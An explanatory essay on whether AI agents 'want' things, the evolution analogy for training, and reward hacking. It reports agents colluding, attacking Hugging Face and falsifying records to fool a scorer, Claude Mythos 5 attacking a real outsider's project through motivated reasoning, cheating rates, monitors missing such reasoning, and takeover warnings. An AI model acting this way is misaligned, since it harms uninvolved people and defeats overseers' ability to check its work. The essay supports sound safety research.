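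It is also unclear whether the assistant is the only thing in the system with preferences. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. In one, the model is an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. In the other, the model is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide the model's task, with heads for a pleasant task and tails for a harmful one. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with heads 88 percent of the time and tails 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the model usually gave the two results about equal chances before post-training.

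The assistant was not speaking at that point, so its preferences had somehow affected the user's lines. This could mean the model itself has preferences, or that the assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. The experiment rules out only the simplest version of the operating system view, in which post-training changes nothing but the assistant's lines.

Training by reward may eventually produce behaviour that no character explains. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level from rewards, without human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour need not come from a character. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their stories and advice to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages reward hacking. Marks and colleagues did not notice the character account becoming less accurate in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training,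 but they think it could become much less useful as post-training grows further.

They give an example of how a system could deceive people without a deceptive character. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers reward the model for being well informed but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice usually and Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know who won, and Alice never gets the question. An overseer who judged the honesty of each character would find nothing wrong, but could discover the switch by asking about other events from the same summer.

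## Does it help to describe AI agents as wanting things?

Dennett argued that a person playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win, and this is still the best-known argument for saying that a machine wants something. Goedecke gives a modern version with Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Stockfish chooses every move by multiplying numbers, but "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a particular move better. Anyone who accepts that explanation will also expect Stockfish to respond to the next threat to its king, even in a new position.

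A want that an observer makes up after each move doesn't help in this way. Suppose a program gives away its queen for nothing, and the observer says it wanted to lose the queen. That explains the move but doesn't predict any others. If the program then gives away a rook, the observer can add a want to lose rooks. So it helps to describe a machine as wanting things only if the wants stay the same from one case to the next and lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. "It wants to win" meets this condition, because it predicts that a strong program won't keep giving away pieces for nothing.

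Some people object to the word "want" because it suggests feelings. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes a definition from the mathematician Timothy Gowers that leaves feelings out. For Gowers, a want is "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". People already talk this way about a cat that scratches at the door because it wants to come in. Gowers uses the definition to break down the probability that AI will wipe out humanity:

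P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Here W means that AI has wants, K that those wants include our deaths, and A that AI is capable of killing us. Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%". This follows almost directly from his definition, since developers train models with rewards until the models are very good at getting them. The hard questions are about K and A. Being told that an agent has wants also tells an overseer little without knowing what it wants and what to expect it to do next as a result.

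### What an investigator expected

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission during a test and attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluator METR, afterwards listed what she had wrongly expected to find.

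The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been in contact, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. The agents had also set up several message boards, and the main one held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. Cotra had heard that agents were leaving notes for each other, but she thought the report might be garbled, or that an agent might occasionally have come across a file another had written.

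Cotra was wrong about the motive too. She thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had already found a way to produce the answers. They believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. Cotra also hadn't expected the agents to work so hard at falsifying the records of their actions, or to help each other so much. Agents risked failing their own tasks to find things out for the group, and pressured others to do the same.

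Someone who thinks of agents as separate programs could easily make the first two mistakes. The third is different because Cotra was already describing the agents as wanting something. She guessed that they wanted to steal the answers, as a cheating student might. Her guess was wrong because she did not know what the agents already had or what they believed about the scorer. Their interest in the scorer makes sense if they wanted credit for their answers and believed that the right answer alone would not earn it.

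That explanation came after the fact, but an evaluator could test it. In a secure copy of the test, the evaluator could convince some agents that the scorer checks only the final answer. If the agents want credit, this group should then investigate the scorer less. If they investigate it just as much, the explanation is wrong.

The agents' help for each other is harder to explain this way. We would expect an agent that wanted credit only for its own task to leave the risks to others. A desire for the group to succeed better explains the agents that helped, but it does not fit those that argued or refused.

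### The quarrel over "civilizations"

Many people learned about the incident from a long essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published at the end of August. *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026), a recorded version of the essay, tells the story as one of three AI "civilizations", each rising from the remains of the last. Patel calls two important agents Philip and Alexander, and says that agents "became giddy with excitement" and that many of them "died trying".

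The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called Dwarkesh Patel's language about AI agents dangerously misleading. Marcus (2026) reprinted the core of Seth's argument and endorsed it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth argued that agents do not experience time, feel emotions or want things, and that they cannot die because they were never alive. In his view, they follow their code as water flows down a slope. He thought Patel's language would distract people from OpenAI's lax testing, lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

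In *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Wright (2026) quotes Patel's reply that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without ideas such as intention and motivation. Patel said he would not hesitate to call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization. This is close to Dennett's story of explorers on a strange planet, but in that story natural selection gave a reason to expect sensible behaviour. Patel would need a similar reason to expect it from the agents.

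He also pointed out that the agents called themselves a "collective" and wrote about "sacrifice". Their choice of words is weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing will probably describe joint work as people do, whatever led to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly described carrying the 1 when it had added in another way.

Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, found that people at the same company disagreed about describing AI in human terms. Of two philosophers at Google DeepMind, Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop loaded words such as "suicide", and Henry Shevlin warned about "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of agents as tools may underestimate how active and clever they are. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman calls the technology a tool, while a researcher known as Roon thinks that people who imagine "guys living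 in computers" will be better prepared for the future.

### Prediction, consciousness and blame

The two sides were often answering different questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others. The questions were whether human-like descriptions predict what agents will do, whether agents experience anything, and who is to blame for the attack.

Goedecke's main argument is that describing agents as wanting things helps people predict what they will do. He compares agents to large companies. Amazon has no feelings of its own, but saying that it wants or fears something helps people anticipate its actions. Seth's comparison with water is less useful here, because people can predict where water will go from a map of the hillside, and nobody has a map like that for an agent. Developers did not write the rules in an agent's weights, so saying that it follows its code doesn't help anyone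 predict whether it will attack or refuse.

Some of Patel's words do better than others by this standard. Saying that agents "want" to know how a scorer works helps an overseer guess what they will look at next. Calling them "giddy" adds nothing that the overseer couldn't already see in their excited messages. "Died" could lead to a wrong prediction, because a program can start the same model again a moment later, and the restarted model can pick up whatever the earlier agents left behind. "Civilization" may be more helpful here, since civilizations pass things on to their successors.

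None of these predictions depends on consciousness, because they would work equally well for a conscious agent and an unconscious one that behaved the same way. So Seth could be right about experience and Goedecke right about prediction. Goedecke also says that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, but his argument about prediction doesn't depend on that.

Seth's worry that human-like language encourages belief in AI minds has some support, since the companion video in Chen and colleagues' experiment slightly raised people's ratings of models' emotional capacities. Reminding people that agents are software may not be enough to prevent this. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, notes that people describe AI systems as wanting things even when they know the systems have no inner life. She hypothesizes that they do this because, until recently, only living creatures with bodies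 to look after could hold a fluent conversation. If she is right, people's reactions should depend more on how a system talks than on what they believe about it, and changing the interface should work better than educating users.

The economist Christian Catalini, whom Wright quotes, was mainly concerned about blame. He wrote that the agents did not want to escape, and that people should "follow the money". AI companies are in a race, and security slows them down, so it works against their strongest incentive. (Catalini is predicting what a company will do from what it wants, much as Goedecke does with Amazon.)

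Goedecke answers that describing agents as human-like does not excuse the company. If overenthusiastic interns had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would still be responsible, and nobody would have to prove that the interns were mindless. The logic is right, but Seth and Catalini's claim is also about attention, because readers absorbed in a story about the fall of a civilization may not ask who was supposed to be watching the test. Hou and colleagues' results on responsibility are somewhat reassuring, though a dramatic story might affect readers more than the scattered words in their experiment did.

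### What happened with the talking apes

A year before this quarrel, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised similar language in scientific papers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examined research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. The paper compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

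Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. Researchers can't tell which from one example, and would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense.

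The psychologist Herbert Terrace eventually did this kind of counting with Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee he had hoped would learn language. After hours of studying videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. In one "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim only asked for an orange over and over. He may simply have learned that making a lot of signs brought food sooner. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

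Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming was repeating four of the ape researchers' mistakes. The first was relying on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit by posing as a blind person. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Many studies also lacked a proper comparison. In one, researchers counted an AI system as hacking a chess game if it tried to rewrite the board, but also if it made an unexpected move, because it might have been trying to confuse its opponent. It might also just have played badly. (Summerfield and colleagues accept that the OpenAI model o3 really did cheat, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games.)

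A third problem was that researchers had not worked out what would count as scheming. Some studies told a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then told it to shut down. The model sometimes kept going, which sounded sinister. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with something harmless, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If its responses are inconsistent there too, the shutdown studies may only have shown that models behave inconsistently when their instructions conflict.

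The last mistake was using mental words that the results did not justify. One paper concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them, because the models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. That ability doesn't show that a model knows its own situation, just as a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones does not know whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, a system is deceptive only if it has an accurate picture of the truth while it misleads someone, so a false statement is not enough evidence. Researchers who can't show that the system has this picture should be cautious about using the word "deception". An overseer can ask for the same evidence when an incident report describes an agent as deceptive.

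A comment in *takes from two months as an aspiring llm naturalist*, a LessWrong discussion, considers people who study language models as Jane Goodall studied chimpanzees, by getting to know them. The commenter accepts that this can teach people things they could not learn otherwise. But models are easy to lead, and the commenter suspects that these researchers gradually lose their sense of how meaningful a model's answers are. The commenter admits that the evidence for this is about one and a half cases.

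Summerfield and colleagues expected some people to object that scheming is so dangerous that even weak evidence should count. They replied that the importance of a danger should not change how anyone judges the evidence for it. Precautions that take little money or effort can still be sensible when the evidence is weak. Others might say that models' written reasoning plainly shows them scheming. Summerfield and colleagues called such reasoning suggestive, but it may reflect only part of what determines a model's answer. They fully accepted one objection, that AI systems are improving quickly and chimpanzees were not.

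The ape comparison has held up better as advice about method than as a prediction of results. Terrace looked closely at Nim's signing and found that most of the apparent language was not language, whereas investigators who looked closely at the Hugging Face incident found more organisation than Cotra had expected. Nobody had written a story to tempt those agents into misconduct, though the test did put them under pressure. Cheung reports that the test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks were accidentally impossible. Summerfield and colleagues wanted better experiments because they took the danger of scheming seriously.

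### Asking a model and watching what it does

Their own institute, UK AISI, soon had an incident it could study through experiments. In July 2026, it was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model attacked a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

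Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" to stop models with alignment training from manipulating people. A manager would probably assume the same about a new employee, and few people would think to tell a security tester not to attack strangers.

During the test, Mythos 5 wrote that the person it was attacking was simulated. Perhaps the model wanted to avoid hurting anyone and mistakenly believed that the person wasn't real. If so, correcting the mistake should stop the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no connection to the internet.

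An agent on a long task often works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue in some runs and stopped to ask it about the target in others.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and was outside its task. But the additions did not make it attack less often. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

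These results are evidence against the idea that the model was simply mistaken about the facts. It seems more accurate to say that Mythos 5 wanted to finish the task and would usually obey a direct prohibition, but that learning its target was real did not deter it. An overseer who interviewed the model, as a manager might interview an applicant, would have wrongly predicted its behavior even though it gave the right answers.

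People also do things they call wrong, so a gap between words and actions does not by itself make the model unlike a person. But if the model were like a decent person with a false belief, the facts should have made some difference. All of the seven models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

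Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's behaviour as a form of "motivated reasoning", another term from human psychology, which means reaching the conclusion one would like to reach. As evidence, they found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the target was simulated. For example, it cited a project file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use these too. All the clearly bad reasons they found favoured the target being simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Less capable Claude models gave fewer such reasons, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers think that training to complete tasks may be the cause, but their evidence for this is indirect.

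In its review of other incidents, Anthropic used the terms "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". These terms are a better guide to what an overseer should look for than the image of a villain with a secret plan. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for an admission of bad intent could miss an agent that has convinced itself the attack is allowed. In the replays, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

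The researchers also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios, each with a target the model was allowed to attack. They measured how often the models tried to attack an outsider instead, and looked at the reasons the models gave for holding back.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
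| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low rates for the newer Claude models may not mean that they are safer. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the scenario was a test of their alignment, and they might behave differently without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it said that its tool results were made up.

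Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but their stated reasons lead to different predictions. If GPT-5.5 held back only because the attack was too difficult, it should attack more often when the obstacles are removed, whereas removing them should make no difference to Opus 5.5 if it held back because the attack was wrong. These reasons can be inaccurate, so an overseer should run both models again in a simulation where the attack is easy.

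## Does evolution tell us what training will produce?

People often explain how an AI system could acquire unwanted aims by comparing training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training might likewise select for one thing and produce a system that wants another. Some well-known arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic rely on this comparison, but critics say it proves much less than it seems to.

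### The argument, step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured genes by a single measure, how many copies of themselves they left in later generations. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced humans, who mostly do not aim to spread their genes. They want things such as sweet food, sex and friendship, which used to lead to surviving children.
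3. When people's surroundings changed, these wants and reproduction came apart. People now eat sweeteners that contain almost no energy, and they use contraception.
4. Training a neural network resembles natural selection. A process changes a system again and again according to a score, and nobody writes the system's aims into it.
5. Therefore, training a network for one goal may produce a system with other goals, which behaves well in training and differently in new surroundings.

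Hubinger and colleagues (2019) made the argument more precise in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches among possible actions or plans for the ones that best meet some objective. A person is an optimizer in this sense, but a plant is not, because it only responds in ways that natural selection built in. Someone who decides not to have children may serve their own objective well but evolution's poorly.

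The paper separates two ways training could go wrong. The score may fail to measure what the designers want (the outer alignment problem), or the system may pursue something other than what the score measures (the inner alignment problem). Evolution had no designer with intentions, so contraception illustrates only the inner problem. Hubinger and colleagues did not claim that every trained network is an optimizer, and they discussed which conditions make optimizers more likely.

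Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter*. He asked why evolution did not give people the concept of genetic fitness and let them work out the rest. A creature that wanted only to spread its genes would still eat, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction. It would stop eating fatty food if it learned that such food no longer helped, and it "wouldn't invent condoms or cookies". Evolution instead produced many separate drives. By analogy, a trained network might have a jumble of drives rather than a single wrong goal.

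Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes one of the book's central arguments, which is that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that those drives lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or an unfamiliar situation. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, likewise calls it "very likely" that a superhuman AI would pursue the wrong goals.

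The evolution of humans is a single case. It can show that a selection process sometimes produces creatures whose aims differ from what it selects for, but it can't show how often, so the claim that training is "very likely" to do the same needs other evidence.

### How selection and gradient descent differ

Developers train networks by gradient descent. For each weight, a program calculates a slope, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves the weight the other way:

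new weight = old weight − rate × slope

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is (w − 3)², so the best value is 3. If w is 1, the slope of the error is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the error falls from 4 to 2.56.

Natural selection would have to adjust a weight by trying variants. If a higher weight were better, a creature with a weight of 1.1 would tend to leave more offspring than one with 0.9. This works nearly as well as gradient descent for a single weight, but when there are billions, gradient descent adjusts each one in a direction calculated for it, while selection depends on which whole creature happened to do better.

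| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome. Each brain then develops and learns from the beginning | The weights themselves |
| How it changes | Variants arise at random, and those that leave more offspring become common | A program calculates how each weight affects the error or reward, and adjusts it |
| Information in each step | How many offspring each creature left, which also depends on luck | A separate number for every weight, though a single reward for a long task carries little information about which actions earned it |
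| Inspection and correction | Nobody inspects or corrects anything | Developers can test the model, examine its internals, change the score and train it again |
| New surroundings | A city, for example, in which a new generation grows up and learns | Unfamiliar tasks or tools, which the model meets with weights that normally no longer change |

Some of these differences make training look safer than evolution. A genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so natural selection could give people only rough drives, and people had to learn the rest. Gradient descent adjusts the weights directly and can shape behaviour in much more detail.

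But detailed control over behaviour in training does not determine what a system will do elsewhere. Suppose a company trains an agent to handle complaints and gives it a point whenever a customer clicks "solved". As long as customers click only when their problem is gone, an agent that aims to solve problems and an agent that aims to get clicks will earn the same points, so training gives no reason to prefer either. They will act differently once an agent finds a way to get a click without solving the problem.

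Developers can look for such differences and retrain the model, which is probably the most important disanalogy in the table. How much this helps depends on whether they find the problem. Problems are harder to find in models that recognise tests, and a developer who sees only good behaviour has nothing to correct.

### Is growing up a better comparison?

The best-known criticism of the analogy came from the AI researcher Quintin Pope, responding to Soares's prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. Supporters of the prediction pointed to human history. Evolution took millions of years to build the human brain, and then people went from stone tools to spacecraft in almost no time by comparison.

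Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explained that burst of progress by something that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only slight changes in the balance of genes carry over. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, each generation could start from what the last one had learned. Gradient descent never had this waste, since the weights keep what training puts into them, so there is no similar store of lost learning to release. (The waste was not total in animals either. Young songbirds and chimpanzees learn from their elders.)

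Pope also objects that the contraception argument treats the ancestral world as training and the modern world as use after release. People's brains learn all their lives from pleasure, pain and surprise, and a modern person's brain has done all of that learning in modern surroundings. Pope therefore counts ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. The closest human equivalent of a released model in an unfamiliar setting would be a Stone Age adult who suddenly arrived in a city, and there is no record of what such a person would want.

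On this view, a person's lifetime is a better match for training than evolution is. Evolution is more like the work of the engineers who decide how to build and train a network.

That reply weakens the argument, but part of the argument still holds. The genome that natural selection shaped in the old surroundings carries over into the new ones, where people have fewer children as a result. Similarly, if a company keeps a training method because its last three models turned out well, then applies the method to very different tasks, the next model may turn out badly.

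Comparing training to a lifetime doesn't remove the worry either. A child praised for good marks may come to love the subject, want the praise, or learn to cheat. Parents can often influence which of these happens, and they do better than evolution's record on contraception would suggest, but they don't fully control the outcome.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected that Pope went too far by ruling out evolution as evidence of any kind. People regularly forecast from past cases that work differently from the new one, and Pope's standard would rule out most of those forecasts. This seems a fair defence of using evolution as a source of hypotheses. But a forecaster who relies on it still has to explain why the large differences between evolution and training don't matter.

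### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, objected in 2024 to almost all analogies about AI risk. He had collected comparisons with aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and the sorcerer's apprentice, and thought people kept mistaking them for arguments. He believed these comparisons give the impression that somebody has a detailed, credible account of how AI will behave, when nobody does.

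Barnett's best example is a comparison that Ajeya Cotra had passed on from a podcast, that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is cute when small but may attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why the comparison should be to a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever, since people raise retrievers too and they rarely attack anyone. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-raised creature *could* turn dangerous, but to show that an AI probably *will*, someone would need a reason to think that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

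He made the same point about evolution, which can illustrate how a system's goals could differ from its training goal but doesn't establish that this is likely. Someone who wanted to suggest the opposite could have picked learning within a lifetime as the analogy.

The retriever comparison is better in one way than Barnett's argument required. Dog breeding is also selection, but people inspect each generation and choose which animals to breed. Breeders wanted friendly dogs and mostly got them. They also selected bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. So selection with a designer can achieve the intended result and still have unintended effects, which is a less dramatic lesson than people usually draw from contraception.

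Barnett wanted specific arguments about AI rather than better analogies. He also offered his own picture, in which AI systems learn from human culture, share many human concepts and take up roles in society, while people inspect them and engineering directly determines their behaviour. One critic replied that Barnett gave no detailed model for this picture either, and that calling it a straightforward extrapolation only hid the intuitions behind it. The events of 2026 count against the claim about engineering, because OpenAI's agents set up message boards and attacked Hugging Face, which its engineers had not designed them to do.

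Everyone in these disputes accepts that humans want things besides spreading their genes, and that contraception lets them pursue some of those things without reproducing. The doubtful premise is that training resembles natural selection closely enough to produce a similar result. Given the differences between the two processes, the argument supports the modest conclusion that high scores in training do not guarantee that a network has the aims its designers intended. Estimating how likely or how severe a bad outcome would be requires evidence about neural networks themselves.

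### Would strange drives have to be dangerous?

Carlsmith takes seriously Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that training will produce strange, inhuman drives, but he doubts that this alone would be fatal.

If developers built a system to pursue some long-term outcome as hard as it could, even a small error in its aims might be disastrous. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim instead for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue. Such a system does not need to care about the same future as people do, just as a driver can stop reliably at red lights for reasons unrelated to the traffic engineers' own. It does need to refuse in every dangerous situation it actually meets.

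He compares this with software that recognises images. Some tiny changes to a picture that would never fool a person do fool the software, so it must work differently from human vision. It can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

Carlsmith sees limits to this reply. Unfamiliar drives make it harder to predict how a system will act in a new case. A system that rejects one forbidden action may also find a similar one that its drives permit and that does just as much harm. He thinks depending on strange drives to restrain an AI smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

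### What Christiano warned about

An early, simple case confirmed the general prediction that training on a score can produce something other than the intended aim. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to win races, but players also earned points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

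The fault here is in the score, so contraception is a poor comparison. People who have no children have failed by evolution's measure, whereas the boat did very well by the measure that trained it. A cuckoo is a closer comparison. It lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves those birds to raise its chicks, which looks like cheating but is a complete success by natural selection's measure.

Ten years later, Paul Christiano gave a far more serious warning about scores. He helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened a series of three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions,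 and people who wanted to stop them would be unable to. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip".

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, argued that training rewards AI systems for high scores and does not teach them to want to help people. They argued that as the systems become more capable, they learn to game the grading. Christiano's example was Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project, in which the model also posed as a user of the software to persuade the person maintaining it. In another lecture, he said that systems already adjust their behaviour in tests to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

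Christiano's view carries some weight because it has changed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. His estimates are still one expert's judgment. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He expects better graders and repairs to known loopholes to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

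His reasoning about scores starts from what developers reward and what models have done, so it does not rely on the analogy to evolution. Barnett had asked for this kind of specific argument.

### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

If training on scores taught every model to game its grading, we would expect them all to do it fairly often. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

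| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the developer doesn't fully explain the differences, because Google's models range from 8 to almost 63 percent.

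All these models went through broadly similar training, so an analogy about training in general applies equally to each of them and can't explain why one cheats in most runs and another hardly ever does. The difference must come from details the analogy leaves out, such as how easy the training tasks were to cheat on, whether anyone caught the cheating, and what else the developers taught the model. An overseer who relied on the analogy would expect too little cheating from Gemini 3.8 Flash or too much from GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on how they interpreted it.

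The UK's AI Security Institute similarly concluded from an earlier test that cheating depends heavily on the particular training methods, including alignment training, and not only on how capable a model is. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news account, reports that five models attempted to cheat in 7.8 percent (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1 percent (GPT-5.4) of cybersecurity tests. The institute counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. It used a language model to read the full record of each run, and treated the rates as minimums because that monitor could miss cases.

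OpenAI's models had the highest cheating rates in that test and the lowest in Gray Swan's. The later models may cheat less, but the tasks and the definitions of cheating also differed. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a task, and crossing boundaries as cheating. In one of its cases, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent may have been trying to score well regardless of the consequences, or it may have been careless.

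Low rates on ordinary tasks may prove little against the evolution argument, because it concerns more powerful systems in unfamiliar surroundings. A model that recognises a test could also be hiding its usual behaviour. But if the argument is only about those more powerful systems, it doesn't help predict how agents will behave on the tasks they do today. An official deciding whether to approve GPT-6.2 Astra for office work should therefore give Gray Swan's result more weight than the analogy with contraception.

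Even a model's measured rate of cheating can change sharply with its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents submitted work to a shared record that their teammates could read. When they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent for the rest.

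The experiments compared agents built on the same models, so these differences came from what the agents read. Agents in a team could therefore cheat far more often than tests of agents working alone would suggest. Evolution is of little help in understanding this, and infection would be a better analogy.

### Wanting a reward and being shaped by one

A model trained by reward does not necessarily want the reward, though people often say it does. Evolution shaped people's wants by selecting for reproduction, without making reproduction the thing most people want. Reward in training could likewise shape what a model does without the model pursuing reward at all.

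Training scores change a model's weights even if the model never reads the scores, as differences in reproduction changed the genome. Suppose a model attempts a coding task ten times, and a program gives each attempt 1 point if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Four attempts pass, so the average is 0.4. A common method makes the text of each passing attempt more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the text of each failing attempt less likely, in proportion to 0.4. If one of the passing attempts rewrote the tests instead of fixing the code, its text gets the same boost as those that fixed the code.

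Training also boosts whatever reasoning came before the cheat. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) uses this kind of analysis to explain why training can favour bad excuses even if nobody grades the reasoning. If an agent convinces itself that a forbidden shortcut is allowed, takes it and succeeds, training strengthens the excuse along with the shortcut. That would fit Mythos 5's weak reasons for thinking its target was simulated.

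Baum also considers what happens when a monitor penalises violations but misses some of them. In a simple version of the calculation, breaking a rule pays on average if

(increase in the chance of success) × (reward for success) > (chance of detection) × (penalty)

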